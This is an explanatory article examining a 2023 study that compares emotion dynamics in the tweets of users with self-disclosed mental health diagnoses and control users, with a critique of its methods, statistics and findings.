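# Emotion Dynamics in Tweets as Markers of Mental Health: The 2023 Study by Teodorescu, Cheng, Fyshe and Mohammad

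## What the study asked, and the ideas behind it

Teodorescu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Language and Mental Health*, asked whether patterns of emotional change in tweets differ between people who have disclosed a mental health diagnosis and people who have not. They found that, on average, the patterns do differ. On every measure, at least one of seven diagnosis groups differed from a control group of users without a disclosed diagnosis, though the differences were small. The researchers drew conclusions only about large groups, not about specific individuals or what anyone felt at a particular moment.

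The seven conditions were attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), bipolar disorder, depression, major depressive disorder, obsessive-compulsive disorder, post-partum depression and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). All the posts came from Twitter, now X, and the diagnoses came from the users' own public statements.

Daniela Teodorescu, the first author, did the work as a master's student in computing science at the University of Alberta. The thesis *Computing Emotion Dynamics from Text and Exploring their use as Biosocial Markers* (Teodorescu, 2023) describes how the collaborators divided the work. Alona Fyshe, who belongs to both the computing science and psychology departments at Alberta, supervised. Tiffany Cheng, at Carleton University, advised on the statistics and helped review the psychological literature. Saif M. Mohammad, of the National Research Council Canada, studies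 how people express feelings in language and had helped invent the measures the study used.

Mohammad also writes on the ethics of this kind of research. In *Ethics Sheets for AI Tasks*, Mohammad (2021) proposed the ethics sheet, a document that sets out the ethical considerations of a whole AI task rather than one system or dataset. Mohammad's 2022 *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis* lists fifty considerations, including the difference between conclusions about groups and conclusions about individuals.

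### Emotion dynamics in psychology

Emotion dynamics are the patterns in how a person's emotions change over time. Two people can have the same average mood over a week even if one stayed close to it and the other swung between elation and misery. Asking them only how the week went will not distinguish them, so psychologists have participants rate their feelings repeatedly, for example three times a day for five days or five times a day for ten. The researchers then compute each person's average rating, the spread around that average, and sometimes how quickly the person reaches an emotional peak and comes back from it.

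The main evidence that such patterns matter for health is a meta-analysis by Houben, Van Den Noortgate and Kuppens (2015), *The relation between short-term emotion dynamics and psychological well-being*, which pooled 793 results from 79 earlier articles with 11,381 participants. It looked at variability (the standard deviation of one person's ratings), instability (the size of the jump from one rating to the next) and inertia (how closely each rating resembles the one before it). People with lower well-being had more of all three. The correlations were −0.178 for variability, −0.205 for instability and −0.151 for inertia, and they were stronger for negative emotions than for positive ones.

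The same people can be both more unstable and more inert. If a person's ratings have variance σ², and each rating correlates with the next at φ, then the average squared jump between ratings is 2σ²(1 − φ). A mood that is slow to shift (high φ) can therefore still make large jumps if its variance is large enough. Squared, the correlations with well-being account for only 2 to 4 percent of its variation.

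The meta-analysis did not pool results on average mood itself, so Teodorescu and colleagues cite Heller, Fox and Davidson (2018), who found more depression and anxiety among people whose negative feelings were higher on average. For slow recovery, they cite Kragel, Hariri and LaBar (2022) and Houben and colleagues' suggestion that strong reactions followed by a slow return to baseline are a sign of poor psychological health.

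Psychologists disagree about how much measures of emotional change add to average emotion in predicting well-being. Heller and colleagues found that variability was no longer associated with depression once they accounted for average mood and speed of recovery. Dejonckheere, Mestdagh and colleagues (2019), in *Complex affect dynamics add limited information to the prediction of psychological well-being*, analysed data from 15 studies with 1,777 participants. They found that the measures of change overlap considerably and add little to average mood and plain variance in predicting life satisfaction, depressive symptoms and borderline symptoms. Their co-authors included Houben and Kuppens, who also work in this field. Teodorescu and colleagues do not cite the paper. Its results suggest that average emotion and variability would provide most of the predictive power in tweets too, and that measures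 of speed would add less. *Contribution of Emotion Dynamics to Adolescent Psychosocial Well-Being*, a study protocol from 2026, describes a plan to follow adolescents for 18 months and test which of these patterns predict their well-being.

### From questionnaires to text

Self-reports have known faults. People answer them under some social pressure to appear happy. They are also laborious to collect, which keeps studies short and small; the articles in the 2015 meta-analysis had about 144 participants each. And a rating is only a proxy for the feeling, as Hipson and Mohammad (2021) pointed out in *Emotion Dynamics in Movie Dialogues*, where they proposed words as an alternative. A happy person is likely to use more happy words than usual, and an angry person more angry ones, so a researcher with a long enough run of someone's words can follow the changes without asking any questions. Hipson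 and Mohammad called the resulting measures utterance emotion dynamics (UED). They capture the same patterns that psychologists study through self-reports, but use the emotion words a person writes or says.

Using text solves the problem of scale. Teodorescu and colleagues studied 14,166 users, more people than all the articles in the meta-analysis combined. It is less clear whether text solves the problem of bias, because people write tweets for an audience and presumably want to seem happy there as well as on questionnaires.

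Hipson and Mohammad first tried the measures on film scripts. They scored 2,687 characters, each with at least 50 turns of dialogue, and some of the results fit what a viewer would expect. In *The Shining*, Jack, who is losing his sanity, had a variability of 0.166, compared with 0.135 for Wendy. The least variable character was Data, the *Star Trek* android who is supposed to feel almost nothing. But the second least variable was Riker, a human officer in the same film, which suggests that the score reflects the style of a script as well as a character's temperament. Because screenwriters invent both the words and the feelings, Hipson and Mohammad had nothing outside the scripts to check the scores against. In an appendix, they warned against using UED to draw conclusions about an individual's mental health without meaningful consent and clinical data.

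Vishnubhotla and Mohammad (2022) extended the work to real people in *Tweet Emotion Dynamics*, collecting more than 45 million tweets from the United States and Canada and computing the measures for 170,000 users. In both countries the words in tweets became more negative in 2020, the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, and more positive again in 2021. In one of the two Canadian samples, the average positivity of a tweet, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.668 in 2019 to 0.662 in 2020, then rose to 0.669 in 2021. An average over very many tweets can reflect a real event, but the change is tiny.

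*Utterance Emotion Dynamics in Children's Poems* (Teodorescu, Fyshe and Mohammad, 2023) next scored about 61,000 poems by schoolchildren in grades 1 to 12. The older the children, the more negative their words, the more those words varied, and the faster they moved to an emotional peak and back. Two groups' scores may therefore differ only because one group is older. *The Emotion Dynamics of Literary Novels* (2024) returned to fiction and included separate rates for dips below a person's usual range and climbs above it, whereas the general rates count movement in either direction.

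Mohammad co-authored all three earlier UED studies, on films, tweets and poems, but none of them linked the measures to anyone's diagnosis. The limited evidence from other research was puzzling. Seabrook and colleagues (2018) found that greater emotional variability went with milder depression on Twitter, which contradicted their own findings on Facebook. Manabe and colleagues (2021) found that young people more prone to psychological distress used more positive words when writing imaginative stories. It was therefore unclear whether the links psychologists had found in questionnaires would appear in tweets.

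### Valence, arousal and dominance

Teodorescu and colleagues describe emotion along three dimensions. Valence runs from negative to positive. *Using large language models to estimate features of multi-word expressions* (2024) cites a large survey of word ratings in which "vacation" scored 8.5 for valence on a scale from 1 to 9. Arousal runs from sluggish to active, and in the same ratings "calm" is near the bottom and "insanity" near the top. Dominance runs from powerless to in control. The 2023 study used the NRC VAD lexicon, a list of about 20,000 scored English words. *Ousiometrics* (2021), an analysis of that lexicon, reports that "president" and "powerful" are both high in dominance.

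Every word in that lexicon has a score from 0 to 1 on each dimension. Vishnubhotla and Mohammad report that "despair" scores 0.11 for valence, 0.79 for arousal and 0.25 for dominance, which marks it as unpleasant, agitated and rather powerless. They give "nice" scores of 0.93, 0.44 and 0.65.

Research on emotion dynamics has traditionally covered only valence, so much of the 2023 study's novelty came from adding arousal and dominance. The three dimensions are not three separate tests, though. Vishnubhotla and Mohammad call them largely independent, but *Ousiometrics* treats them as overlapping in this lexicon. The two words above are consistent with overlap, since the more pleasant one is also the more powerful. If valence and dominance overlap, a group's lower scores on both are not fully independent findings.

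### Why "biosocial marker"

A biomarker is a measurable feature that goes with a disease or another biological state. Language meets the usual criteria, because a dose of ketamine or damage to the brain's blood vessels can change how a person speaks. But the psychiatrist Palaniyappan (2021) argued in *More than a biomarker* that the label is too narrow. A person's vocabulary range is also related to the income level of their neighbourhood. A randomized trial in Bucharest comparing foster care with institutional care found profound effects on the children's vocabulary and the length of their utterances.

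Patterns in word use that go with a health condition can also depend on which language a person speaks. English speakers with psychosis tend to use "I" more and "we" less, but this pattern cannot simply carry over to Tamil, which has one form of "we" that includes the listener and another that does not. Brain volume does not depend on language in this way. Such patterns are therefore called "biosocial markers", which are measurable features that go with a health condition and are shaped by both biology and social circumstances.

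Palaniyappan illustrates the practical worry with an example. If people who dropped out of school develop psychosis more often and also speak less coherently, a program that predicts psychosis from incoherent speech may be detecting little more than a lack of schooling, and it will do badly where nearly everyone finishes school.

Teodorescu and colleagues adopted the term, along with a firm restriction on it. They write that language varies so much between social groups that one should be sceptical of universal markers, and that language markers alone cannot predict a mental health condition. A physician has a great deal of clinical and personal information that a tweet lacks. The researchers expect the markers to be more informative among people who share a region, a culture or a platform.

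*Linguistic Markers in At-Risk Mental States Using Natural Language Processing*, a 2026 systematic review of research on people in at-risk mental states, includes one study that predicted psychosis from features of language with 79 percent accuracy and another that reached 90 percent. In the second study, some of the predictive words came from a clinical interview. These results seem to contradict Teodorescu and colleagues, but a clinician's judgement had already narrowed the group of people being assessed, much as they envisage.

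The term does not fit the new setting perfectly. Palaniyappan was writing about psychosis, and mostly about vocabulary and sentence structure, whereas Teodorescu and colleagues apply the idea to emotion words and to seven conditions that do not include schizophrenia. The social factor they examined was the average number of likes on a user's posts, which is quite different from schooling or family income.

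### The four research questions

For each of the seven diagnoses, Teodorescu and colleagues asked how the group compares with the control group:

1. Does the average emotional state differ?
2. Does emotional variability differ, that is, how widely a person's scores spread around that person's mean?
3. Does the rise rate differ, the speed at which emotions move from a person's usual range (the home base) to a peak?
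4. Does the recovery rate differ, the speed at which they return from the peak to the home base?

They asked each question separately for valence, arousal and dominance, which makes 12 comparisons for each diagnosis and 84 in all. For valence, the psychological literature suggests that people with a diagnosis should show a lower average, wider variability, a faster rise and a slower recovery. It provides much less basis for predictions about arousal and dominance.

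## From a person's tweets to four measures

### Finding people with a self-disclosed diagnosis

Teodorescu's team used tweets that other researchers had collected. For *Twitter-STMHD* (2022), Suhavi, Singh and colleagues searched Twitter for the words "diagnosed with" followed by the name of one of eight conditions (the seven in the 2023 study and anxiety). The search included abbreviations, synonyms and misspellings of the names, and it returned 152,618 tweets.

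Most of these tweets did not disclose the user's own diagnosis. The search also matched tweets like "My mother got diagnosed with adhd" and "I was not diagnosed with depression", so the team read half of the tweets by hand. Two people judged each tweet, and it counted only if both thought the user was reporting their own diagnosis. About 26,000 of roughly 76,000 tweets passed. A licensed clinical psychologist then judged a sample of 500 and disagreed with the team on four, which gives the 99.2 percent accuracy figure.

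For the other half, the team wrote stricter search patterns, with rules about negation words, the length of the tweet and the gap between the disclosure phrase and the condition's name. They tested these patterns on the half they had read by hand, where the readers had accepted 94 percent of the tweets the patterns picked out. That figure is probably slightly too high, since the team had written the patterns by studying the same tweets. It also doesn't account for disclosures the patterns missed. The patterns found 17,152 disclosures in their half, compared with 26,117 in the hand-read half, so they presumably missed a third or more. A missed disclosure leaves a person out of the dataset, which does less harm than a false entry. If both accuracy figures are right, about 3 percent of the disclosures in the dataset are misreadings.

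Both figures measure how well the team read tweets, but the tweets themselves may be untrue. In their Limitations section, Teodorescu and colleagues note that users may claim a diagnosis no clinician has made, perhaps to manage how others see them. Someone with both depression and ADHD may mention only the ADHD, and some controls may have a diagnosis they never tweeted about. The researchers suggest repeating the study with people whose formal diagnoses have been confirmed.

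Newer studies have the same difficulty. Pal, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *X-pressing Intimacy*, collected about 824,000 tweets with 40 search phrases and warn that the phrases do not verify a diagnosis. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Mental Health Self-Disclosure Becomes Visible*, were much stricter, keeping 739 of 83,140 candidate Reddit users, but they too do not treat a disclosure as a clinical fact. They cite earlier work in which models trained on social media labels did poorly on clinically diagnosed patients.

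Such wrong labels tend to make differences between groups look smaller. Suppose that a share p of a diagnosis group does not have the condition, that a share q of the control group does, and that these mislabeled people tweet like their true group. The measured difference between the two group averages is then (1 − p − q) times the true difference. With p at 3 percent and q at 10 percent, the measured difference would be 87 percent of the true one. The formula fails if people who falsely claim a diagnosis tweet in an unusual style of their own, which is quite possible.

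### Four years of tweets, and the controls

Suhavi and colleagues aimed to collect each person's tweets from two years before the disclosure to two years after it. They chose two years because it was the longest observation period that the DSM-5, the standard psychiatric manual, suggests for any of the eight conditions. The latest disclosures date from May 2021, less than two years before the dataset came out, so the full two years of later tweets did not yet exist for those users. A disclosure can also come long after the diagnosis, as when an adult tweets about having had ADHD since childhood.

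The 2023 study pools all of a person's tweets into one set of scores, so a bad few months may not show up in the averages. Ma and colleagues found that, for six of the eight conditions they studied on Reddit, language about distress in the year before disclosure was strongest in the final month.

The controls came from a random sample of tweets posted between January 2017 and May 2021, the same period as the disclosures. Matching the period matters because tweets in general became more negative in 2020. Suhavi and colleagues used a list of relevant terms to find and remove control users who had ever tweeted about mental health. They also removed users from all groups who had fewer than 50 tweets or more than 5,000 followers, since those with so many followers might be celebrities or organisations. They describe matching the controls for number and period, but not for age or sex. Age could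 matter here, as it did in the children's poems.

All these tweets also predate Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in October 2022. Pal and colleagues found that disclosure tweets contained fewer words expressing anxiety and sadness after the purchase, so the dataset may be a poor guide to how people write on X now.

### Filtering the users

Teodorescu and colleagues wanted patterns particular to each condition, so they removed 1,272 users who had disclosed more than one. Anxiety and depression overlapped so often that they dropped the anxiety group, 4,843 users in the original dataset, and kept the larger depression group. They also deleted retweets, tweets with links and tweets in languages other than English. Finally, within each group, they kept only users whose number of posts fell between the 25th and 75th percentiles. The table combines their counts with the original group sizes from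 Teodorescu's thesis.

| Group | Users before filtering | Users after filtering | Average posts per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADHD | 8,095 | 3,866 | 2,122 |
| Bipolar disorder | 1,651 | 721 | 3,193 |
| Depression | 6,803 | 3,017 | 2,084 |
| Major depressive disorder | 325 | 133 | 2,403 |
| Obsessive-compulsive disorder | 1,325 | 605 | 1,823 |
| Post-partum depression | 547 | 105 | 1,671 |
| PTSD | 3,414 | 1,622 | 1,945 |
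| All seven conditions | 22,160 | 10,069 | 2,177 |
| Control | 8,199 | 4,097 | 1,614 |

Keeping only the middle half explains most of the loss in nearly every group. The exception is post-partum depression, which lost four-fifths of its users, perhaps because many had also disclosed another condition. The 105 who remain provide only weak support for any conclusion.

The rule was meant to exclude people who post very rarely or very often. But falling silent for months or posting all night might itself be part of an illness, and the results don't cover the people excluded for it. The rule was applied separately within each group, so it didn't even out the number of posts between groups. Users with bipolar disorder still averaged twice as many posts as the controls.

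Mental health conditions often occur together, so removing people with several diagnoses may also make the sample less representative, as the researchers acknowledge. The division between the depression and major depressive disorder groups depends partly on the words people used. Major depressive disorder is a form of depression, and many of the 3,017 people in the depression group may have had that diagnosis but used the everyday word for it.

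As a supplementary check, Teodorescu and colleagues applied the same procedure to eRisk 2018, a Reddit dataset that David Losada and colleagues had built for research on early detection. After filtering, it had 106 users who had disclosed depression and 749 controls. They wrote less than the Twitter users. Those with depression averaged 234 posts and the controls 360, over about 500 days. The dataset covers only depression. Its one real advantage is that Losada's team did not exclude controls who discussed depression.

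### Turning words into scores

The scores come from the NRC VAD lexicon, but the 2023 study used a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 as the neutral midpoint, instead of the original 0 to 1. The conversion was presumably to double each score and subtract 1, which would change the valence of "despair" from 0.11 to −0.78 and that of "nice" from 0.93 to 0.86. This would also double the distances between scores, so the study's variability scores are not directly comparable with those of the film characters.

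Teodorescu preferred averaging word scores, a cruder method than a neural network that reads whole sentences, because anyone can see which words produced a score and because it needs far less computing power. There was also some evidence that it works. Teodorescu and Mohammad had tested both approaches on 36 datasets in which people had rated the emotion of each text. They averaged the human ratings over successive stretches of text to get an emotion arc, a line showing how emotion changes over time, and checked how closely the automatic arcs followed it. Arcs from word lists correlated almost perfectly with the human ones and were about as good as those from machine learning. In the study of children's poems, a neural model produced much the same trends by age as word scores did for valence, fear and sadness, though less so for anger and joy.

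Word lists did well in those tests only when each point on the arc averaged many texts, typically 50 to 100. For the mental health study, Teodorescu used only five tweets per point. According to the thesis, each score is the average over a window of five tweets, which moves forward one tweet at a time, so tweets 1 to 5 give the first score and tweets 2 to 6 the second. A person's overall average draws on about 2,000 tweets and should be fairly reliable. The measures of speed depend on individual points on the arc, and the tests give much less reason to trust those.

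Averaging over overlapping windows also shapes the arc. If the scores of individual tweets were unrelated, with standard deviation s, the five-tweet averages would have a standard deviation of s/√5, or about 0.45s. Neighbouring averages would correlate at 0.8 because they share four tweets. One furious tweet therefore shifts up to five consecutive averages in the same direction, even if the anger lasted a minute.

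The calculation uses the order of the tweets but ignores the time between them. Teodorescu and colleagues justify this with Houben and colleagues' finding that the link between emotion dynamics and well-being does not depend on the timescale. However, the groups post at different rates. The average user with bipolar disorder has 3,193 posts, which over four years is about 2.2 a day, and the average control has 1,614, or about 1.1 a day. A window of five tweets therefore covers a little over two days for the user with bipolar disorder and between four and five days for the control, so an emotion arc that changes quickly from tweet to tweet may change slowly when measured in days.

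A word list scores "happy" as positive even in "not happy", and "sick" as negative even when it is slang for excellent. Hipson and Mohammad concede that the lexicon ignores neighbouring words. They argue that most words have one dominant meaning and that errors matter little when the scores cover a great many words. This is reasonable for random errors, but averaging does not remove errors that are more common in one group's tweets than in another's. If people with a diagnosis negate positive words more often, or use more slang, the comparison between groups will stay biased however many tweets it includes.

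### The four measures, with an example

Let v₁, v₂, …, v_N be one person's successive scores, and v̄ their mean. Suppose a person's ten valence scores are 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. This person is mildly positive most of the time and has one brief high.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average emotion | v̄ = Σvᵢ / N | 2.5 / 10 = 0.25 |
| Variability | SD = √(Σ(vᵢ − v̄)² / N) | √(0.365 / 10) ≈ 0.19 |
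| Rise rate | peak distance / length of the rise | 0.26 / 2 ≈ 0.13 |
| Recovery rate | peak distance / length of the recovery | 0.26 / 1 ≈ 0.26 |

Both rates depend on the home base, the band within one standard deviation of the mean. Here it runs from about 0.06 to 0.44. The scores stay inside it until they reach 0.5, which begins what Hipson and Mohammad call a displacement. Its peak is the point furthest from the home base, 0.7. The peak distance is the distance from the edge of the band to the peak, which is 0.7 − 0.44 = 0.26. The scores take two steps to go from the last score inside the band (0.3) to the peak, and one step to return inside (0.2). A real user has many displacements, and the published rates are averages over all of them.

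The definitions leave some room for interpretation. Hipson and Mohammad's formula for the home base is that of a confidence interval. It divides the variance by N, so the band narrows as a person writes more, and in the example it would extend only about 0.06 either side of the mean. But they explain the formula as one standard deviation from the mean, and Teodorescu and colleagues adopt that definition. The rise rate also depends on where the rise starts. Counting from the first score outside the band (0.5) leaves one step to the peak instead of two, which doubles the rate.

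The unit of length is another complication. Hipson and Mohammad count words, and the example treats each new score as one word after the last. When the window moves by a tweet, the natural unit is a tweet, although Teodorescu's thesis still defines both rates per word. A rate of 0.13 therefore means little by itself, but rates can be compared between groups whose tweets went through the same program.

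A recovery rate can be high because the recovery is short or because the swings are large, since the rate is a distance divided by a number of steps. Suppose a second person has the same ups and downs at the same moments, but each score is only half as far from the mean. The standard deviation, the home base and the peak distance all halve, while the number of steps stays the same. The second person's rates are about 0.06 and 0.13, half those of the first, though both take exactly as long to rise and to recover. A group with greater variability will thus tend to have higher rise and recovery rates even if its members take no less time to return to normal. Psychologists who associate poor mental health with slow recovery usually mean time, so this measure does not directly test their prediction.

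*The Emotion Dynamics of Literary Novels* uses separate rates for dips and climbs in emotion, but the 2023 study does not, so it also loses the direction of change. Separate rates would have been useful for mental health, where negative emotions matter most.

### Mood or subject matter

A person can write about depression without being sad at the time. Someone who recommends a therapist, argues about the cost of medication or comforts a friend will use words with low valence scores, and the program will record a low point. This could affect the two groups differently, because Suhavi and colleagues removed every control user who had tweeted about mental health but kept and flagged such tweets from users with a diagnosis. Teodorescu and colleagues' detailed list of filtering steps does not include removing the flagged tweets.

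Even a small amount of tweeting about mental health could produce the differences in average valence that the study reports. Suppose that 5 percent of a person's tweets are about mental health and that their valence is 0.4 lower than that of the rest. These tweets lower the person's average by 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02, which is about the size of the reported differences. Variability would also rise, because the scores would change as the person switched subjects. The disclosure tweet hardly matters because it is one of about 2,000, though Ma and colleagues removed disclosure posts from their Reddit data as a precaution.

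The exclusion rule may also have produced atypical controls. The average control user had nearly 10,000 tweets in the dataset before filtering. Someone who never mentions mental health in that many tweets may be unusually private, or may use the account mainly for football or work, and could well write in a more even tone than most people without a diagnosis.

The Reddit data partly address this objection because the controls there were free to discuss depression, so a difference that appears on both platforms is harder to attribute to the exclusion rule. Topic could still play a part, since people who have depression probably write about it more than people who do not. The Reddit check also covers only 106 users and one condition, so it cannot support the results for the other six groups.

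## Comparing the groups and testing the differences

### The tests

After scoring every user on every measure, Teodorescu and colleagues had to decide whether the groups' averages differed by more than chance would produce. The usual method is analysis of variance (ANOVA), which compares the differences between group averages with the differences between people within each group. The resulting ratio, called F, should be close to 1 if the groups do not really differ.

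Ordinary ANOVA assumes that scores are equally spread out in every group. Levene's test showed that this assumption failed for all twelve combinations of measure and emotion dimension. The researchers therefore used Welch's ANOVA, which weights each group by its size divided by its variance, so that small or widely scattered groups count for less.

A high F means only that at least one of the eight groups differs from the others. To find out which, the researchers ran Games-Howell tests, which compare two groups at a time. For each pair, the test divides the difference between the averages by √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂), where s² is a group's variance and n its size. The result must be larger than it would for a single comparison, because eight groups make 28 pairs and a few of those would look different by chance.

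That correction covers the pairs within one measure. The researchers describe no correction across the twelve measures, but one would change little. Eleven of the twelve Welch tests gave a p-value (the probability of an F at least this large if the groups were really the same) below 0.001, and the test for the rise rate of arousal gave 0.006. The simplest correction, multiplying each p-value by twelve, would raise the one for arousal to 0.072, above the usual threshold of 0.05, and leave the other eleven below it.

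Both tests also assume that the people in the data are independent of one another. The researchers acknowledge that this is not quite true, because users have friends in other groups and read some of the same posts.

### Which groups differed

The table lists the groups that differed significantly from the controls. MDD stands for major depressive disorder, OCD for obsessive-compulsive disorder, and PPD for post-partum depression. The last column gives the effect size, omega squared (ω²), which is the share of a measure's variation that group membership accounts for.

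| Measure | Groups that differed from the controls | ω² |
|---|---|---|
| Average valence | Lower in ADHD, MDD, PTSD | 0.0068 |
| Average arousal | Lower in all but MDD and PTSD | 0.0157 |
| Average dominance | Lower in all seven | 0.0268 |
| Valence variability | Higher in all but PPD | 0.0331 |
| Arousal variability | Higher in all seven | 0.0312 |
| Dominance variability | Higher in all seven | 0.0191 |
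| Valence rise rate | Higher in depression, MDD, PTSD | 0.0044 |
| Arousal rise rate | Higher in PTSD | 0.0009 |
| Dominance rise rate | Higher in ADHD, depression, OCD | 0.0026 |
| Valence recovery rate | Higher in bipolar disorder, depression, MDD, PTSD | 0.0039 |
| Arousal recovery rate | Higher in all but bipolar disorder and PPD | 0.0021 |
| Dominance recovery rate | Higher in all but bipolar disorder and PPD | 0.0044 |

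Of the 84 comparisons with the controls, 56 were significant. In each of these, the diagnosis group had a lower average, higher variability or a higher rate.

The psychological literature's prediction that valence would vary more held in six of the seven groups. Its predictions of a lower average valence and a faster rise each held in three groups, and its prediction of a slower recovery held in none.

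The most surprising result is that the depression group's average valence was not significantly lower than the controls'. Sample size probably doesn't explain this, because the group has 3,017 users, and the study detected a difference of 0.018 in the ADHD group, which has 3,866. Teodorescu and colleagues say their results agree with earlier findings of lower valence in depression, citing the major depressive disorder group. But that group has 133 users, and most of the users who disclosed depression were in the larger group, where valence was not significantly lower.

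Failing to find a difference is weaker evidence that none exists when the group is small. If scores are about equally spread out in each group, comparing the 105 users who disclosed post-partum depression with the controls involves more than four times as much uncertainty as comparing the ADHD group with the controls. So valence variability may well be higher in post-partum depression too.

Dominance is the only dimension on which every diagnosis group had a lower average than the control group, and the researchers think it may be an important indicator of well-being. Although dominance and valence scores overlap in the lexicon, four groups (bipolar disorder, depression, OCD and PPD) scored lower on dominance without scoring significantly lower on valence. This suggests that the dominance result doesn't just reflect lower valence.

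The uniform results call for some caution because the researchers compared all seven groups with the same 4,097 controls. Anything odd about those users, such as never having tweeted about mental health, would affect all seven comparisons. The study aimed to find patterns particular to each condition, but it mostly found one pattern that the conditions share.

### How large the differences are

The published effect sizes fit the formula ω² = 7(F − 1) / (7(F − 1) + N), where 7 is the number of groups minus one and N is the 14,166 users. For valence variability, F was 70.30, so ω² is 485 / (485 + 14,166), or 0.033. Differences among the eight groups therefore account for 3.3 percent of the variation in that measure, and the rest is variation among people in the same group. The 3.3 percent includes differences between one diagnosis and another as well as differences between having a diagnosis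 and having none.

Teodorescu and colleagues call an effect below 0.01 very small and one from 0.01 to 0.06 small. By that scale, five of the twelve effects are small, and the other seven, average valence and all six rates, are very small. With a sample this large, almost any difference can be statistically significant. The difference in the rise rate for arousal was significant with an effect size of just 0.0009.

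The raw differences are also small on a scale that runs from −1 to 1. Compared with the controls, average valence was 0.018 lower in the ADHD group, and valence variability was 0.017 higher in the major depressive disorder group. The largest difference was also in the major depressive disorder group, whose average dominance was 0.059 lower. For comparison, the average valence of Canadian tweets fell by 0.012 on this scale in the first year of the pandemic.

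### Why recovery looked faster

Wherever recovery rates differed in the tweets, the diagnosis group had the higher rate, although psychologists would expect slower recovery in these groups. Teodorescu and colleagues call this an interesting result that others could explore further if it appears in other media, such as Reddit, but it did not appear in their own Reddit data.

The way the measure works probably explains much of this. As the earlier example of two people showed, larger swings raise both the rise rate and the recovery rate even when they don't last longer. Groups with greater variability should therefore tend to have higher rates, even if no one in them calms down sooner.

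The published differences fit this explanation well for valence:

| Group | Valence variability, compared with controls | Valence recovery rate, compared with controls |
|---|---|---|
| MDD | +0.017 | +0.004 |
| Bipolar disorder | +0.015 | +0.002 |
| PTSD | +0.015 | +0.002 |
| Depression | +0.013 | +0.002 |
| OCD | +0.010 | not significant |
| ADHD | +0.008 | not significant |
| PPD | not significant | not significant |

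The four groups with the largest differences in variability are the four with higher recovery rates. The rise and recovery rates also varied together. In the MDD group, both valence rates were 0.004 higher than the controls', and in the depression and PTSD groups both were 0.002 higher. The film characters that Hipson and Mohammad scored also averaged 0.05 on both rates. Someone who reacts strongly and recovers slowly should instead have a high rise rate and a low recovery rate. Both rates may largely measure the size of the swings.

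Dominance fits this pattern less well. The bipolar group had the second-largest difference in dominance variability (0.008), but neither of its dominance rates differed significantly. The ADHD group had a smaller difference in variability (0.006), yet both of its rates were higher. Variability therefore probably doesn't fully explain the differences in rates.

Displacement length, a measure of time defined by Hipson and Mohammad, would settle the matter. It counts the words a person says between leaving the home base and returning to it. *The Emotion Dynamics of Literary Novels* reports that characters' dips in valence lasted 106 words on average and their rises lasted 87. The 2023 study does not report displacement length.

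A recovery rate from tweets may also not measure what psychologists mean by recovery, because nobody knows whether a displacement in a run of tweets started with bad news, say, or only a change of subject. Lapate and Heller (2020), in *Context matters for affective chronometry*, argue that recovery is informative when researchers measure it after a definite emotional event. For example, people with and without depression can have similar baseline levels of the stress hormone cortisol, but after a stressful laboratory task the levels of those with depression recover more poorly, a difference that shows 25 minutes or more after the task ends.

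### Likes, age and other explanations

Teodorescu and colleagues checked whether the differences depended on how popular a user's posts were, because social circumstances shape language. They grouped users by average likes per post, in steps of two likes up to eight, and plotted each diagnosis group against the controls.

Most of the differences persisted at every level. Among users who averaged four to six likes, however, the PTSD group's arousal rise rate crossed the controls' line, as did the dominance recovery rates of the ADHD and PTSD groups. The researchers concluded that the measures are robust indicators even when users' social characteristics vary somewhat.

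The check is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The researchers judged the plots by eye and report no statistical test of them. Half of all users averaged 1.2 likes or fewer, and three-quarters averaged 2.11 or fewer, so most fell into the lowest band, leaving far fewer in the higher ones. More importantly, likes are a poor stand-in for the most important social factors. The study did not control for age, gender or income, and the people who disclosed post-partum depression are presumably nearly all women, unlike the controls. The researchers say they plan to examine demographics, including socioeconomic status, in later work.

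The evidence counts against tweet length as an alternative explanation for the differences. Shorter tweets contain fewer scored words, so their average score varies more, and a group that wrote shorter tweets would appear more variable. In *Emotion Granularity from Text*, Vishnubhotla, Teodorescu and colleagues (2024) used the same Twitter dataset with somewhat different filters, and the controls wrote the shortest tweets, averaging 16.2 words compared with 16.4 to 19.4 for the diagnosis groups. Tweet length should therefore have made the controls look more variable, but the 2023 study found the opposite.

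### The comparison with Reddit

On Twitter, the depression group differed from the controls on ten of the twelve measures. On Reddit it differed on three, each in the same direction and by nearly the same amount as on Twitter. Average dominance was 0.041 lower than in the controls on Reddit and 0.040 lower on Twitter. Valence variability was 0.014 higher on Reddit and 0.013 higher on Twitter, and dominance variability was 0.006 higher on both.

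Because the Reddit controls were free to discuss depression, the Reddit results are the strongest evidence that the Twitter results for those three measures do not come only from an unusual control group. They don't provide such evidence for average arousal, arousal variability or either rate, none of which differed significantly on Reddit. With 106 users who had disclosed depression, the Reddit data could easily miss differences in the rates as small as 0.002, so failing to find them is not good evidence that they don't exist.

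### Other studies of social media

In a 2024 study, Vishnubhotla and colleagues, including Teodorescu and Mohammad from the 2023 study, looked at emotion granularity, the ability to tell similar emotions apart. Someone with low granularity may feel generally bad where another person would distinguish anger from sadness. The researchers scored each user's posts for eight emotions, such as fear, joy and trust, and tracked how each score changed over time. They calculated how closely the scores for similar emotions moved together, and treated a closer match as lower granularity.

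A later study compared 19,324 Twitter users who had disclosed one of eight conditions (the earlier seven plus anxiety) with 6,001 controls. Overall granularity was lower in every group except post-partum depression, and it was also lower for depression on Reddit. Unlike in the 2023 study, the researchers deleted words tied to mental health, such as "anxious" and "panic attack", from their word list and confirmed that the groups did not differ in how specific their nouns and verbs were in general. The findings make it more plausible that people with these diagnoses use emotion words differently even when they are not discussing their condition. But this was a second measurement of largely the same people as in the 2023 study, not an independent replication.

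Some of its results also depended on the window size, meaning how much text the researchers scored at a time. When they scored single posts, most of the groups mixed unlike emotions, such as joy and fear, more than the controls did. When they scored stretches of 100 or 500 words, the result reversed for several groups, including depression and PTSD. The 2023 study reports results for only one window size and suggests that varying such settings might clarify the results for rise and recovery.

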